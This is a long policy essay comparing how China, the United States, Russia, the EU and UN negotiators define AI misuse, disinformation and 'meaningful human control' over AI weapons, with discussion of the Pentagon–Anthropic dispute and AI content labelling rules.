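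In the first phase of China's campaign, officials targeted AI products that lacked the required registration, unlabelled AI content, and software that swaps faces or clones voices. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) reports that the CAC's Shanghai office penalised three applications for offering services without completing the required procedures. Under this definition, a company can be guilty of AI misuse for offering a service that the state has not cleared, even if nobody does anything harmful with it.

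The second phase turned to content and conduct. *China Launches Special Campaign* (Wininger) lists rumours alongside false information and pornography. The regulator also targeted people who used AI to impersonate a victim's relatives and steal money, as well as the "internet water army" (groups paid to post comments). China Daily (2025) had reported in February that the CAC planned penalties for using such groups to manipulate public opinion.

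Much of this would be popular in any country. Nobody wants a stranger to clone their daughter's voice and ask for money. A Chinese regulator could adopt much of Anthropic's wording on these points unchanged. Anthropic bans impersonation and fake commenters too, and its ban on misleading information covers claims about laws and the standards of a "governing body".

Rumour fits less well beside fraud. Fraudsters and impersonators deceive people deliberately, but someone who passes on a rumour may believe it, and it may be true, as the post about hidden deaths in an epidemic might be. Listing rumours with fraud makes it easy to treat both as the same kind of wrong before anyone has checked which rumours are false.

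By June 2025 the authorities had removed more than 3,500 AI products and 960,000 pieces of content, and closed or penalised more than 3,700 accounts. These totals cover the first phase, before officials concentrated on rumours, so they are weak evidence of how much political speech the campaign suppressed. The CAC began another round in spring 2026.

Anthropic bans some of the work that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is required to do. A CAC official who used Claude to pick out content for removal would be misusing it under Anthropic's rule against helping governments censor. Anthropic would itself be committing misuse, as the CAC defines it, if it offered Claude to the Chinese public without filing with the agency.

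### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised the same question inside a democracy. The most detailed account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all of the restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

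On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders. He called their concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not give in by five o'clock on 27 February, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat treated Claude as essential, although the first treated it as too dangerous to use.

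Anthropic held out. On the 27th, President Trump announced the ban on federal use of its products and called it a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to defence.

Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without people, much as a manufacturer prints a maximum load on a ladder. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, supported the company with a brief describing how much data the department and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to it. Even if an agency obtained each piece of data lawfully, software that combines them can reveal where a person worships or whom they meet. Requiring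 that uses be lawful gives little protection if lawmakers did not foresee this.

The government's best argument is about who should make such decisions. Hegseth said that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces. The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies, makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* and adds that a supplier who can withhold or change a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. According to Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, Anthropic had said that officials would have to call the company for permission if they needed an exception. A commander under attack would have good reason to object to having to make that call.

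This is a strong argument for buying from another supplier, but a much weaker one for barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had plenty to choose from.

A contract that permits "any lawful use" transfers the judgement about misuse from the company to whoever makes and interprets the law, so it is not a neutral alternative to the company's values. In the United States, that includes Congress and the courts, although the executive often interprets surveillance law first and in secret. In China, it is ultimately the Party, so the Chinese police could sign such a contract without changing their practices.

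The courts have disagreed about the penalties. Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down his decision under one of them and blocked the wider bans, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. Undisputed evidence also showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

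The appeals court that sided with the Pentagon in September ruled on the other law. Its majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, but the judges are ruling on what a government may do to a supplier that disagrees, so even a final judgment may not settle whether mass surveillance is a misuse of AI.

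Company limits may also restrict use less than either side implied. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon existed only on paper, since it could neither see nor block what officials asked Claude. The Intercept (2026) complained that the public had no proof that OpenAI's contract kept to the company's stated limits.

### Naming the people at a banned march

Suppose the warehouse workers' stoppage grows into a march through the city centre. The city bans the march, 2,000 people march anyway, and the police want software to match faces on video to names.

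The Chinese authorities would see this as ordinary policing, in which the police identify marchers who broke the law. Nothing in the reported aims of the CAC's campaign rules this out, since the campaign targeted companies and users rather than the police.

Under Anthropic's general policy, it would be misuse for police to identify people in a crowd with AI, because they would be using facial recognition and tracking people without their consent. OpenAI forbids live identification. Whether it also forbids searching a recording the next morning is less clear. Its ban on face databases without consent may rule that out, but the company also reserves the right to approve police uses case by case.

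Under a contract for "any lawful use", whether identifying the marchers counts as misuse would depend on local law and how government lawyers interpret it. Even if the marchers were American and soldiers were identifying them, Anthropic's red line for the Pentagon might not protect them, because it covered *mass* surveillance and people could argue about whether 2,000 faces are enough to qualify.

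As with the leaflet, testing the software wouldn't show whether a use of it counts as misuse. The same program could serve policing in one city and repression in another, depending on whether the ban was justified and what happens to the people it identifies. They might face a small fine after a fair hearing, or they might lose their jobs or disappear into detention.

Western opinion on police use of facial recognition isn't always consistent. After a crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, investigators used the software to help identify some of the rioters, and many people who would have condemned its use in Hong Kong had no objection. They can reply that the rioters attacked police officers and tried to stop a transfer of power. That is a good reason to identify people who commit violence, but not everyone who turned up.

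A rule could allow police to use AI to identify people who commit violence at a demonstration, but not people who only attend. A company or a court could apply this rule without deciding whether a government was democratic. The Chinese government would almost certainly reject it, and some elected governments that ban marches might too.

### Can governments agree to stop only terrorists and criminals?

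Diplomats often avoid this dispute by promising to cooperate against misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs. When American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans raised concerns about China's own misuse of it. Such concerns are a poor basis for joint work, but both governments can condemn a gang that uses AI to empty bank accounts.

They reach agreement by exempting what governments do. The agreement would not cover the police search for marchers, a security service's monitoring tools or an army's autonomous weapons. People who fear their own government more than any terrorist would gain very little from it.

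Nor does the restriction remove the political judgement. In 2020 the United States took the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, off one of its terrorist lists, saying there had been no credible evidence for over a decade that the group still existed. China continued to treat it as a terrorist threat. Democracies also disagree with their own citizens about the label. Britain banned the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation in July 2025, and police then arrested hundreds of people for holding signs in its support. (Disagreement over the word has held up treaties too.)

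The meaning of "criminal" varies even more, since each state writes its own criminal law. Incitement to subvert state power is a crime in China, so a person who asks a chatbot for a pamphlet against one-party rule could count as a criminal misusing AI. The line between state and non-state actors is also unclear. The people who used ChatGPT to pitch a monitoring tool may have been officials, or employees of a private firm hoping to sell them the tool.

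The Anthropic case shows how broadly officials can apply such categories, even in a country with independent courts. One of the two laws Hegseth used concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The department's instructions from 2012 described the danger as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Hegseth applied the law to a company in San Francisco after a contract dispute, and Judge Lin held that the law did not apply.

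Still, there is a good practical case for starting with non-state actors, because states can act against them. A government can arrest someone who is building a chemical weapon on its territory and require local AI companies to block and report such attempts. It cannot arrest a rival's intelligence officers, and it would struggle to check any promise about what they do in secret. The danger is also real, as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo showed in 1995 when it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway. Governments with opposed political systems all had reason to stop a group like that. Agreeing to do so would not mean that they approved of everything the agreement left out.

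This defence works best if the agreement names acts rather than kinds of people. Governments could promise to stop private groups from using AI to make nerve agents or disable hospital computers without first agreeing on a list of terrorists. Disagreement over who counts as a terrorist would matter again if they also promised to share information about suspects. If Beijing asked for the account details of a "terrorist" who had used ChatGPT to organise a banned march, American officials would have to decide whether they were helping with policing or repression.

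## Who decides what counts as disinformation?

Most definitions of disinformation require that the information is false, that the person spreading it intends to deceive or do harm, and that it may cause harm. The EU defines it as false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive people, or to gain money or political advantage, and that may cause public harm. Specialists usually call falsehoods misinformation when the people spreading them believe them.

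Each part of the definition (falsity, intent and harm) gives a government room to protect itself. The agency with the best evidence about what is false may also have the most to hide, as when a health ministry is concealing deaths. Officials have to infer intent, and may be tempted to infer it from the speaker's politics. As for harm, a true report can frighten the public or embarrass an army as much as a false one.

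Russian, Chinese, European and American rules differ over which parts of the definition of disinformation the authorities must prove, and to whom. An invented case helps to compare them. A border war has killed 412 of a country's soldiers, but the defence ministry has announced only 130 deaths. A local reporter collects death notices, photographs of graves and relatives' posts, and uses a chatbot to turn them into an article with the correct total. Nobody leaked a document, and no official approved the article. The article is accurate, so it can't be disinformation under the usual definition.

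### Russia: false or secret

On 4 March 2022, eight days after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia's parliament passed and its president signed a law against false information about the armed forces, all in one working day. Article 207.3 of the Criminal Code punishes spreading "knowingly false information, presented as reliable reports" about the forces' deployment. The basic maximum sentence was three years in prison (Richter 2022, *Criminal liability for "false reports" and "harmful calls" expanded*), which parliament has since raised to five. The maximum in aggravated cases is 15 years.

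The text of the law requires that a statement be false and that the speaker know it, but Russian courts have made both very easy to prove. *Novaya Gazeta and Others v. Russia* (2025), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, describes how. On the first day of the invasion, the media regulator announced that only official Russian sources had reliable information. A Moscow court later tried the opposition politician Vladimir Kara-Murza, partly for saying that Russian troops had bombed hospitals and schools. As proof that this was false, the court relied on a document from the armed forces' own General Staff stating that "Russia was not at war with Ukraine".

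Another court gave the artist Aleksandra Skochilenko seven years for replacing five supermarket price tags with messages against the war. One tag said that 4,300 Russian soldiers had died in the first three days and asked why television was silent about it. The number matched Ukrainian claims at the time and may well have been too high. But someone who repeats a wartime estimate in good faith isn't spreading "knowingly" false information.

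The European Court of Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Russia had violated freedom of expression. It found that the authorities had prosecuted people merely for departing from the official account, without trying to show how their statements threatened anyone's security. Russia, which had left the Council of Europe in 2022, took no part in the case.

The hypothetical reporter would also have to worry about secrecy. In 2022 a court in the Kaliningrad region ruled that a list of Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine was a state secret, although journalists had compiled it from open sources, according to the International Press Institute's *Kaliningrad court recognizes information about Russian soldiers that died in Ukraine*. RFE/RL reports that several news sites then took the list down. The latest official toll, 1,351, was more than two months old. A Russian prosecutor could therefore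 charge the reporter either with publishing a false total, because it contradicts the ministry's, or with revealing a secret, because the total is true.

The politician Lev Shlosberg has experience of both kinds of law. He revealed the deaths of Russian paratroopers in Ukraine and was one of nine people who unsuccessfully challenged a 2015 decree classifying peacetime military deaths (Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, *Russia’s Supreme Court allows Putin to hide Russian military losses in Ukraine*). Wartime deaths were already secret (Meduza, *Supreme Court upholds Putin’s decree classifying peacetime military deaths*, 2015). In August 2026 a court sentenced Shlosberg to 11 years and one month in prison, partly under Article 207.3 for a post he had shared a week before the article became law (JURIST, *Russia sentences anti-war politician Shlosberg to 11 years in prison*, 2026).

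The reporter's photographs could also put them at risk. In September 2026 a court sentenced a man from Yaroslavl to 14 years for treason for allegedly sending pictures of soldiers' graves to Ukrainian intelligence (Meduza's *Yaroslavl man sentenced to 14 years for allegedly sending photos* (2026)). Leaving the country offers only partial protection. On 17 November a Moscow court sentenced Andrei Soldatov, who writes about the security services, to ten years in his absence under Article 207.3 (Meduza's *Longtime chronicler of Russia’s security services, journalist Andrei Soldatov* (2026)).

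The monitoring group OVD-Info counted 285 convictions under Russian speech laws in 2025, 20 per cent fewer than the year before, according to Russia.Post. Prosecutors may be pursuing fewer cases, or fewer people may still be willing to speak. Memorial's *Four Years into the Full-Scale War* (2026) counts at least 4,029 people who have faced politically motivated charges connected with the war, and records no acquittals.

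Russia's best defence is that an enemy can use casualty figures to identify weak units. Ukraine has kept its own losses secret for much the same reason. This is a good argument for some military secrecy, but it doesn't justify calling an accurate figure false or fining people for signs that say "No to war".

### China: rumours and unpublished facts

China's criminal law comes closer to the three-part definition. Since 2015 it has set a penalty of up to seven years in prison for people who fabricate or deliberately spread false information about dangers, epidemics, disasters or police matters, if this seriously disturbs social order. Human Rights Watch (2015) warned that the law would punish people who merely share information that departs from the official version. China Daily (2015) defended the law, arguing that a person who doesn't know the information is false commits no crime, and that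 the law covers only emergencies and police cases.

In lesser cases, the police can punish people without a trial. The National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Penalties for Violations* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, lets them detain someone for up to ten days for "deliberately spreading rumors". Police in Wuhan relied on an earlier version in January 2020, when they made the doctor Li Wenliang sign a reprimand for "making false comments". He had warned medical school classmates about what turned out to be COVID-19. The Library of Congress's *FALQs* (2020) cites a Chinese law professor who argued that the warning, even if not exactly accurate, wasn't a rumour, and that Li hadn't intended to spread one. The police withdrew the reprimand in March 2020, after Li had died of the disease.

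Chatbots make intent harder to judge, because a user can publish a falsehood that no human invented. In June 2026, police in Sichuan punished a woman surnamed Dong for a post about a knife attack that never happened. Jiang (2026) reports in *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content* that she had asked the chatbot Doubao for a sensational story that was "true and based on verifiable evidence". The police accepted that she believed AI-generated content was truthful, but called her reckless and treated the post as rumourmongering. Sixth Tone describes an earlier case in which police detained three people over a false statistic that state television attributed to a probable "AI computation error".

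Dong's post caused panic, so the police had good reason to make her delete it. But a ban on deliberately spreading rumours doesn't obviously apply to someone who trusted a chatbot. In practice, the police seem to need only a false statement and a risk of disorder to act.

The chatbot standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China lists "false and harmful information" among its 31 risks. It also requires companies to bring their models' answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This requirement has a sensible basis, since a chatbot can't visit a hospital to count patients and has to rely on what informed people generally believe. But where the state filters the news, mainstream perception tends to follow the official account, so a chatbot that met the requirement in early January 2020 would probably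 have contradicted Li.

Whether the report on military deaths is true hardly affects whether it may be posted. Rules on online military information, in force since March 2025, prohibit posting military secrets and "unpublished information", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead*, and the reporter's total of 412 is plainly unpublished. The China Media Project notes that the same rules require online military information to maintain a favourable image of the armed forces.

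The blogger Qiu Ziming was convicted under a different law. China had announced that four of its soldiers died in a 2020 clash with Indian troops, and Qiu suggested that the real number was higher. A Nanjing court sentenced him to eight months in prison for slandering heroes and martyrs (JURIST's *China blogger jailed for comments on China-India border clash* (2021)). DW's *China jails blogger for 'defaming' dead in border clash* (2021) reports that he had also said the commanding officer survived because of his rank. The offence was insulting the soldiers' honour, so the charge didn't depend on how many had died.

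### Europe: a risk for platforms to manage

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to "civic discourse", elections and public security. It doesn't make disinformation illegal. Since July 2025 the European Commission has used a code of conduct on disinformation to help judge whether platforms comply with the act. Companies that sign the code promise, for example, to cut off advertising money for sites that spread disinformation, act against fake accounts and work with fact-checkers. Twitter, now X, withdrew from an earlier version in 2023.

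The Act wouldn't require a platform to remove the casualty report, but a platform might show it to fewer people if its fact-checkers trusted the ministry's figure. The Act doesn't define "civic discourse" to help the platform decide. A company that neglects such risks can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, while hiding one accurate article costs it almost nothing. The EU has left much of the judgement about what is true to private companies, though users can appeal against their decisions.

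European governments have sometimes decided for themselves what counts as disinformation. In March 2022 they banned the Russian state channels RT and Sputnik as instruments of propaganda for the invasion of Ukraine. The ban covered everything the channels broadcast, true or false, and an EU court upheld it that July. In December 2025 they imposed a travel ban and an asset freeze on Jacques Baud, a retired Swiss colonel whom they called a mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda, without a court first finding that his statements were false. He isn't in prison and can ask EU judges to annul the measures, which are important differences from Russia, but the governments still punished him for his opinions about the war.

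### The United States: officials as the danger

American constitutional law gives officials the least power to punish falsehood. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to exclude false statements in general from free speech protection. Since 1964, officials who sue over false criticism have had to show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Russians in the Novaya Gazeta case cited that rule against their own government.

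The casualty report would be safe. In 1971 the Court allowed newspapers to publish the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War, and the hypothetical reporter used only public sources. The military can still make such reporting harder. In October 2025 the Pentagon told journalists that they could lose their press passes for soliciting information it had not approved for release, even if the information was unclassified. Most large news organisations gave up their passes rather than accept this condition.

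In 2025 the Trump administration also withdrew from much of the government's work against foreign disinformation. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, and the State Department closed its office for tracking foreign propaganda. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreign officials who censor Americans. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

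The administration argues that people who judge truth on the public's behalf will make mistakes and protect their friends. It has some good evidence. In early 2021 Facebook removed posts claiming that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, and in May it allowed them again. But closing the offices that trace foreign campaigns also makes Americans less likely to hear about real ones. The visa bans also involve a political judgement. None of the four campaigners could order a platform to delete anything, but American officials decided that their advocacy was itself a form of censorship.

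### "Information security" against "cybersecurity"

Diplomats were arguing about whether content can be a threat long before chatbots existed. Russia raised "information security" at the United Nations in 1998. Western governments preferred "cybersecurity", meaning the protection of computer systems and their data from break-ins, viruses and sabotage. Russia and China wanted to cover information itself as well as these dangers. A virus that shuts down a power station is a threat under either term, but a foreign website urging people to vote out their government is a threat only under "information security".

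The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members were then China, Russia and four Central Asian states, wrote the broader idea into an agreement in 2009. The agreement's list of threats includes information that harms other states' political and social systems or their "spiritual, moral and cultural" environment, without requiring that the information be false.

In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct for all UN members. Under it, governments would have cooperated to curb information that incited terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermined other countries' stability. Western governments objected that this would give international approval to censorship. The sponsors, now joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, submitted a revised code in 2015. They replaced the clause on stability with a separate promise not to use information technology to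 undermine other states' political stability, and added that people should have the same rights online as offline. The UN adopted neither version, and the dispute continued in the negotiations over its cybercrime convention.

The sponsors had a reasonable point, since words can endanger a country, as they did in 1994 when Rwandan radio helped to incite a genocide. Governments of countries without large media companies also had reason to fear the influence of countries that had them. But the codes would have done little to protect the reporter with the accurate total of 412. A government could say that publishing the figure abroad undermined stability and ask its neighbours to help suppress it.

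Western governments have since moved partway towards the idea they rejected. After Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, they began to treat foreign propaganda as a security problem. The EU now speaks of "foreign information manipulation and interference" and looks mainly for deceptive behaviour, such as networks of fake accounts. This concern is narrower than information security because it doesn't depend on whether a message is unwelcome, though the EU's ban on RT went further. The United States moved the same way but has largely turned back, so Western governments no longer share a single position for Moscow and Beijing to oppose.

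### Can labels avoid the question of truth?

Governments might find it easier to agree on labels that show whether AI produced something, because officials in Beijing and Brussels can both accept that a machine made a picture, whatever they think of what it shows. Both China and the EU now require such labels. The China Internet Information Office (also called the CAC in English) issued China's rules in March 2025 with its *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content*. The EU's rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act.

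| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, but 2 December 2026 for hidden marks from systems already on the market |
| Hidden mark | Provider's name or code and a reference number in the file's metadata | A machine-readable sign that AI made or altered the content |
| Visible label | Broadly required for AI text, images, audio and video | Required for deepfakes and for some text on matters of public interest |
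| Text that a human editor has checked | No general exemption | Exempt if someone takes editorial responsibility |
| Social media platforms | Must look for hidden marks and flag suspected AI content | No matching duty in Article 50 |

The reporter's article would need a visible label in China, but not in the EU if an editor had checked it and the newspaper took responsibility for it. The ministry's false total would not need a label in either place if a press officer had typed it.

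Labels can mislead readers about what to trust. In an experiment published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people rated headlines labeled as AI-written as less accurate, even if the headlines were true. Labels are more useful for a fake video of a general announcing a surrender than for text. Viewers who learn that AI made the video know that the general may never have said it, but knowing that a writer used AI doesn't help readers much in judging whether the facts are right. Anyone can also remove a hidden mark identifying text as AI-written by copying the words into a new file.

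Hidden marks can also help the authorities find out who wrote something. China's mark identifies the company rather than the user, but Chinese services generally have to verify their users' identities. A company that kept the right records could therefore match the reference number in the mark to an account. If a user asks for content without a visible label, the company must keep records, including who received it, for at least six months. The CAC addressed its notice to police departments as well as internet and broadcasting regulators. If someone used a chatbot to write up a list of dead soldiers and then published it, the mark might make them easier to find.

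Article 50 doesn't require marks to identify anyone, although companies could choose to include an account number. WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to document abuses, has argued that systems for tracing content shouldn't require people to reveal who they are. An international rule could require a mark that reads only "made by AI" and forbid one that points to a user. China would then have to give up a way of tracing people who spread rumours, and European police would lose account numbers that could help them find someone who makes fake sexual images of a classmate.

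## What does "meaningful human control" require, and what have states accepted?

Few governments would say in public that machines should decide whom to kill, and many have promised to keep people in control of weapons that use AI. This is easy to promise because "control" is such a broad term. An officer who studies a target for an hour and can call off the strike controls a weapon, but so, in a sense, does an officer who presses "approve" every few seconds. Campaigners added "meaningful" to exclude that second kind of control.

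### Control over each attack

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. In 2013 the group called for meaningful human control over every individual attack, not just over the weapon in general. For example, a commander who sends out a drone to hunt enemy fighters for a week decides to launch it, but doesn't decide whether to kill any particular person it attacks.

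Over the next few years, Article 36 and researchers who shared its aims worked out what such control requires. The person in charge needs information about the target and its surroundings, including why a machine proposed that target. They must have time to consider whether the attack is right, be able to stop it, and answer for the result.

Article 36 didn't say how many minutes or how much information would be enough, and it accepted that "appropriate" or "effective" might have worked as well as "meaningful". It wanted states to settle the details in a treaty, which they still haven't done. In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross was still using the phrase "meaningful human control", in the title of a statement to governments, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

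### The American and Chinese standards

The Pentagon has had its own standard since 2012. Directive 3000.09, which it revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment doesn't have to mean approving each shot. A commander can exercise it beforehand by deciding where to switch a weapon on and what it may attack.

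There is a good case for this flexibility, because a ship's crew facing several incoming missiles may not have time to approve each defensive shot. A captain who switched on an automatic gun over open sea, after checking for friendly aircraft, has made a sensible human decision. But the directive leaves the Pentagon to judge what is appropriate for its own weapons. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, reports that American diplomats again declined to accept fixed thresholds at UN talks in March 2026.

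The directive may also change soon. In June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua article based on Washington Post reporting.

China set out its position in a working paper for the UN talks in 2022. It divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and gave the unacceptable ones five characteristics:

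- They are lethal.
- They work without any human intervention throughout a task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of the conditions or the target.
- They learn for themselves and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

The paper seems to require all five characteristics, and hardly any weapon has them all. A buried landmine has the first four, but it does not learn. A drone that chose its own human targets but could be recalled would not qualify either. An army would have little use for a weapon that did qualify, and the laws of war already prohibit weapons that kill regardless of the target.

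China's definition of an acceptable weapon is more demanding. People must always control it and be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the laws of war. Many weapons are therefore neither acceptable nor unacceptable. The Israeli Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, is a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. It doesn't meet the definition of an unacceptable weapon, because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn, but it doesn't meet the definition of an acceptable one either if nobody can call it back.

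The best defence of the Chinese paper is that a ban has to start with something the major military powers might sign. China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. With a definition this narrow, such a ban would require China to give up almost nothing.

### What the UN talks removed

Since 2014, states have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible rules. One draft would have banned systems without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

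The report that the experts adopted on 4 September 2026 was much weaker than the June draft. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, compares the two texts. The adopted report dropped the requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what a weapon does. It also dropped the prohibition on using a weapon whose effects they could not foresee and limit as the laws of war require, and the ban on a weapon substantially changing its own targets or mission limits without human approval.

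Among the states that wanted them removed, Russia, India and Israel argued that words such as "traceability" were unclear, although a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions the next day. Turkey said that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it to be absolute. Israel also argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm before an attack, based on the information available, rather than foresight of a weapon's effects. The United States called the provision redundant because another one already required compliance with international law.

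The American argument is weaker because the deletions went beyond repetition. Tan, citing The Washington Post, reports that in a closed session on the last day, American and Russian diplomats also secured the removal of the draft's requirement that humans review AI-selected targets before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. Several deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's own directive, so the United States was resisting an international version of rules it already had. That makes some sense for a government that wants to remain free to change them.

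The experts even argued over word order. The June draft called for "human judgment and control", while the final report has "control and human judgment". Portugal and Pakistan were among those who preferred the earlier wording, because in the later one "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", which might then be exercised by a machine. Turkey said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the phrase created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control.

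Even so, Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), considered the report a sufficient basis for a treaty and counted 76 states in favour of negotiating one. Those states could pursue this at the CCW's review conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and the United States also worked to weaken the text. Between about two o'clock and half past three on Saturday morning, the draft's wording changed from "negotiate" an instrument to "elaborate" one.

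Under the final decision, experts are to report back in 2028 on an instrument that could be binding or optional. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to two EU diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The diplomats' list includes several democracies but not China, so states' positions on binding rules don't simply follow their type of government.

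### Twenty seconds per target

An invented case shows how far apart the standards are. An officer at a headquarters approves targets that a computer system proposes. Each target appears with a photograph, an address, a score for how likely the person is to be an enemy fighter, and an estimate of the number of civilians nearby. The officer has 20 seconds to press "approve" or "reject". If the officer approves, a missile takes ten minutes to arrive. The officer can cancel the strike during that time, but will also have to decide on 30 more targets.

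| Standard | Does the procedure meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36's conditions | No | The officer has almost no time to think, and a score doesn't explain why the system chose this person |
| Pentagon directive | Perhaps | Commanders may have exercised judgment earlier, by testing the system and setting strict rules for its use |
| China's 2022 paper | The system is not "unacceptable" | A person intervenes and can stop the attack |
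| UN experts' report | It may not apply | The system may fall outside the report's definition of an autonomous weapon |

The last verdict depends on the word "capable." The UN report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. Here the officer does intervene, but if the army could switch off the approval step, the system might count as capable of working without intervention. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, points out that "capable" greatly widens the definition. A narrower reading would leave out many systems that propose targets to people, including this one.

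In 2025, Pakistan suggested to the experts a useful distinction between human judgment and human control. Human judgment means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the attackers have done what they can to reduce it. Human control means being able to carry out that decision by starting, changing or stopping the attack. The officer has a fair amount of control but exercises very little judgment. Suppose the system learned to recognise fighters by the long objects they carry, and now proposes a man with a crutch as a target. The officer could save him by pressing a button, but may not notice the mistake in time.

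More time would help, but the right amount depends on the target. Twenty seconds may be enough to decide whether to shoot down a missile heading for a ship, because nobody is inside it. Even then, the system can misidentify the target. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew, after its computer classified the plane as an enemy missile. The soldiers controlled the launch but trusted the computer, and a British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide.

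### What Biden, Trump and Xi agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting, in similar wording, so each can hold the other to it.

The 2024 promise covers the decision but not the information behind it. In 2022 the United States had gone further on its own, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decision. The difference could be important. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Replacing someone like Petrov with software wouldn't break the 2024 promise, because his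 job didn't include deciding whether to fire.

Trump and Xi went beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The public knows about their understanding mainly through Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who described it on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it, in which "SI" (super intelligence) is the Trump administration's term for AI:

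- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

These are different promises. A drone that chose to destroy a single truck would probably break the first, but it would break the second only if destroying a truck is a major action. A general could launch an operation and let software run it for a month without breaking the third.

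Nobody has publicly defined the main terms. "Involved" could describe the officer with 20 seconds to decide, or the general who approved the whole campaign and never saw a target. "Major" might mean the number of weapons, the number of deaths or the risk of a wider war. A single missile that killed a head of state would be a small operation with enormous consequences. "Autonomous" is unclear for a system that asks permission but fires if nobody answers within 20 seconds. "SI", read literally, could exclude the simple image-recognition software in a cheap drone.

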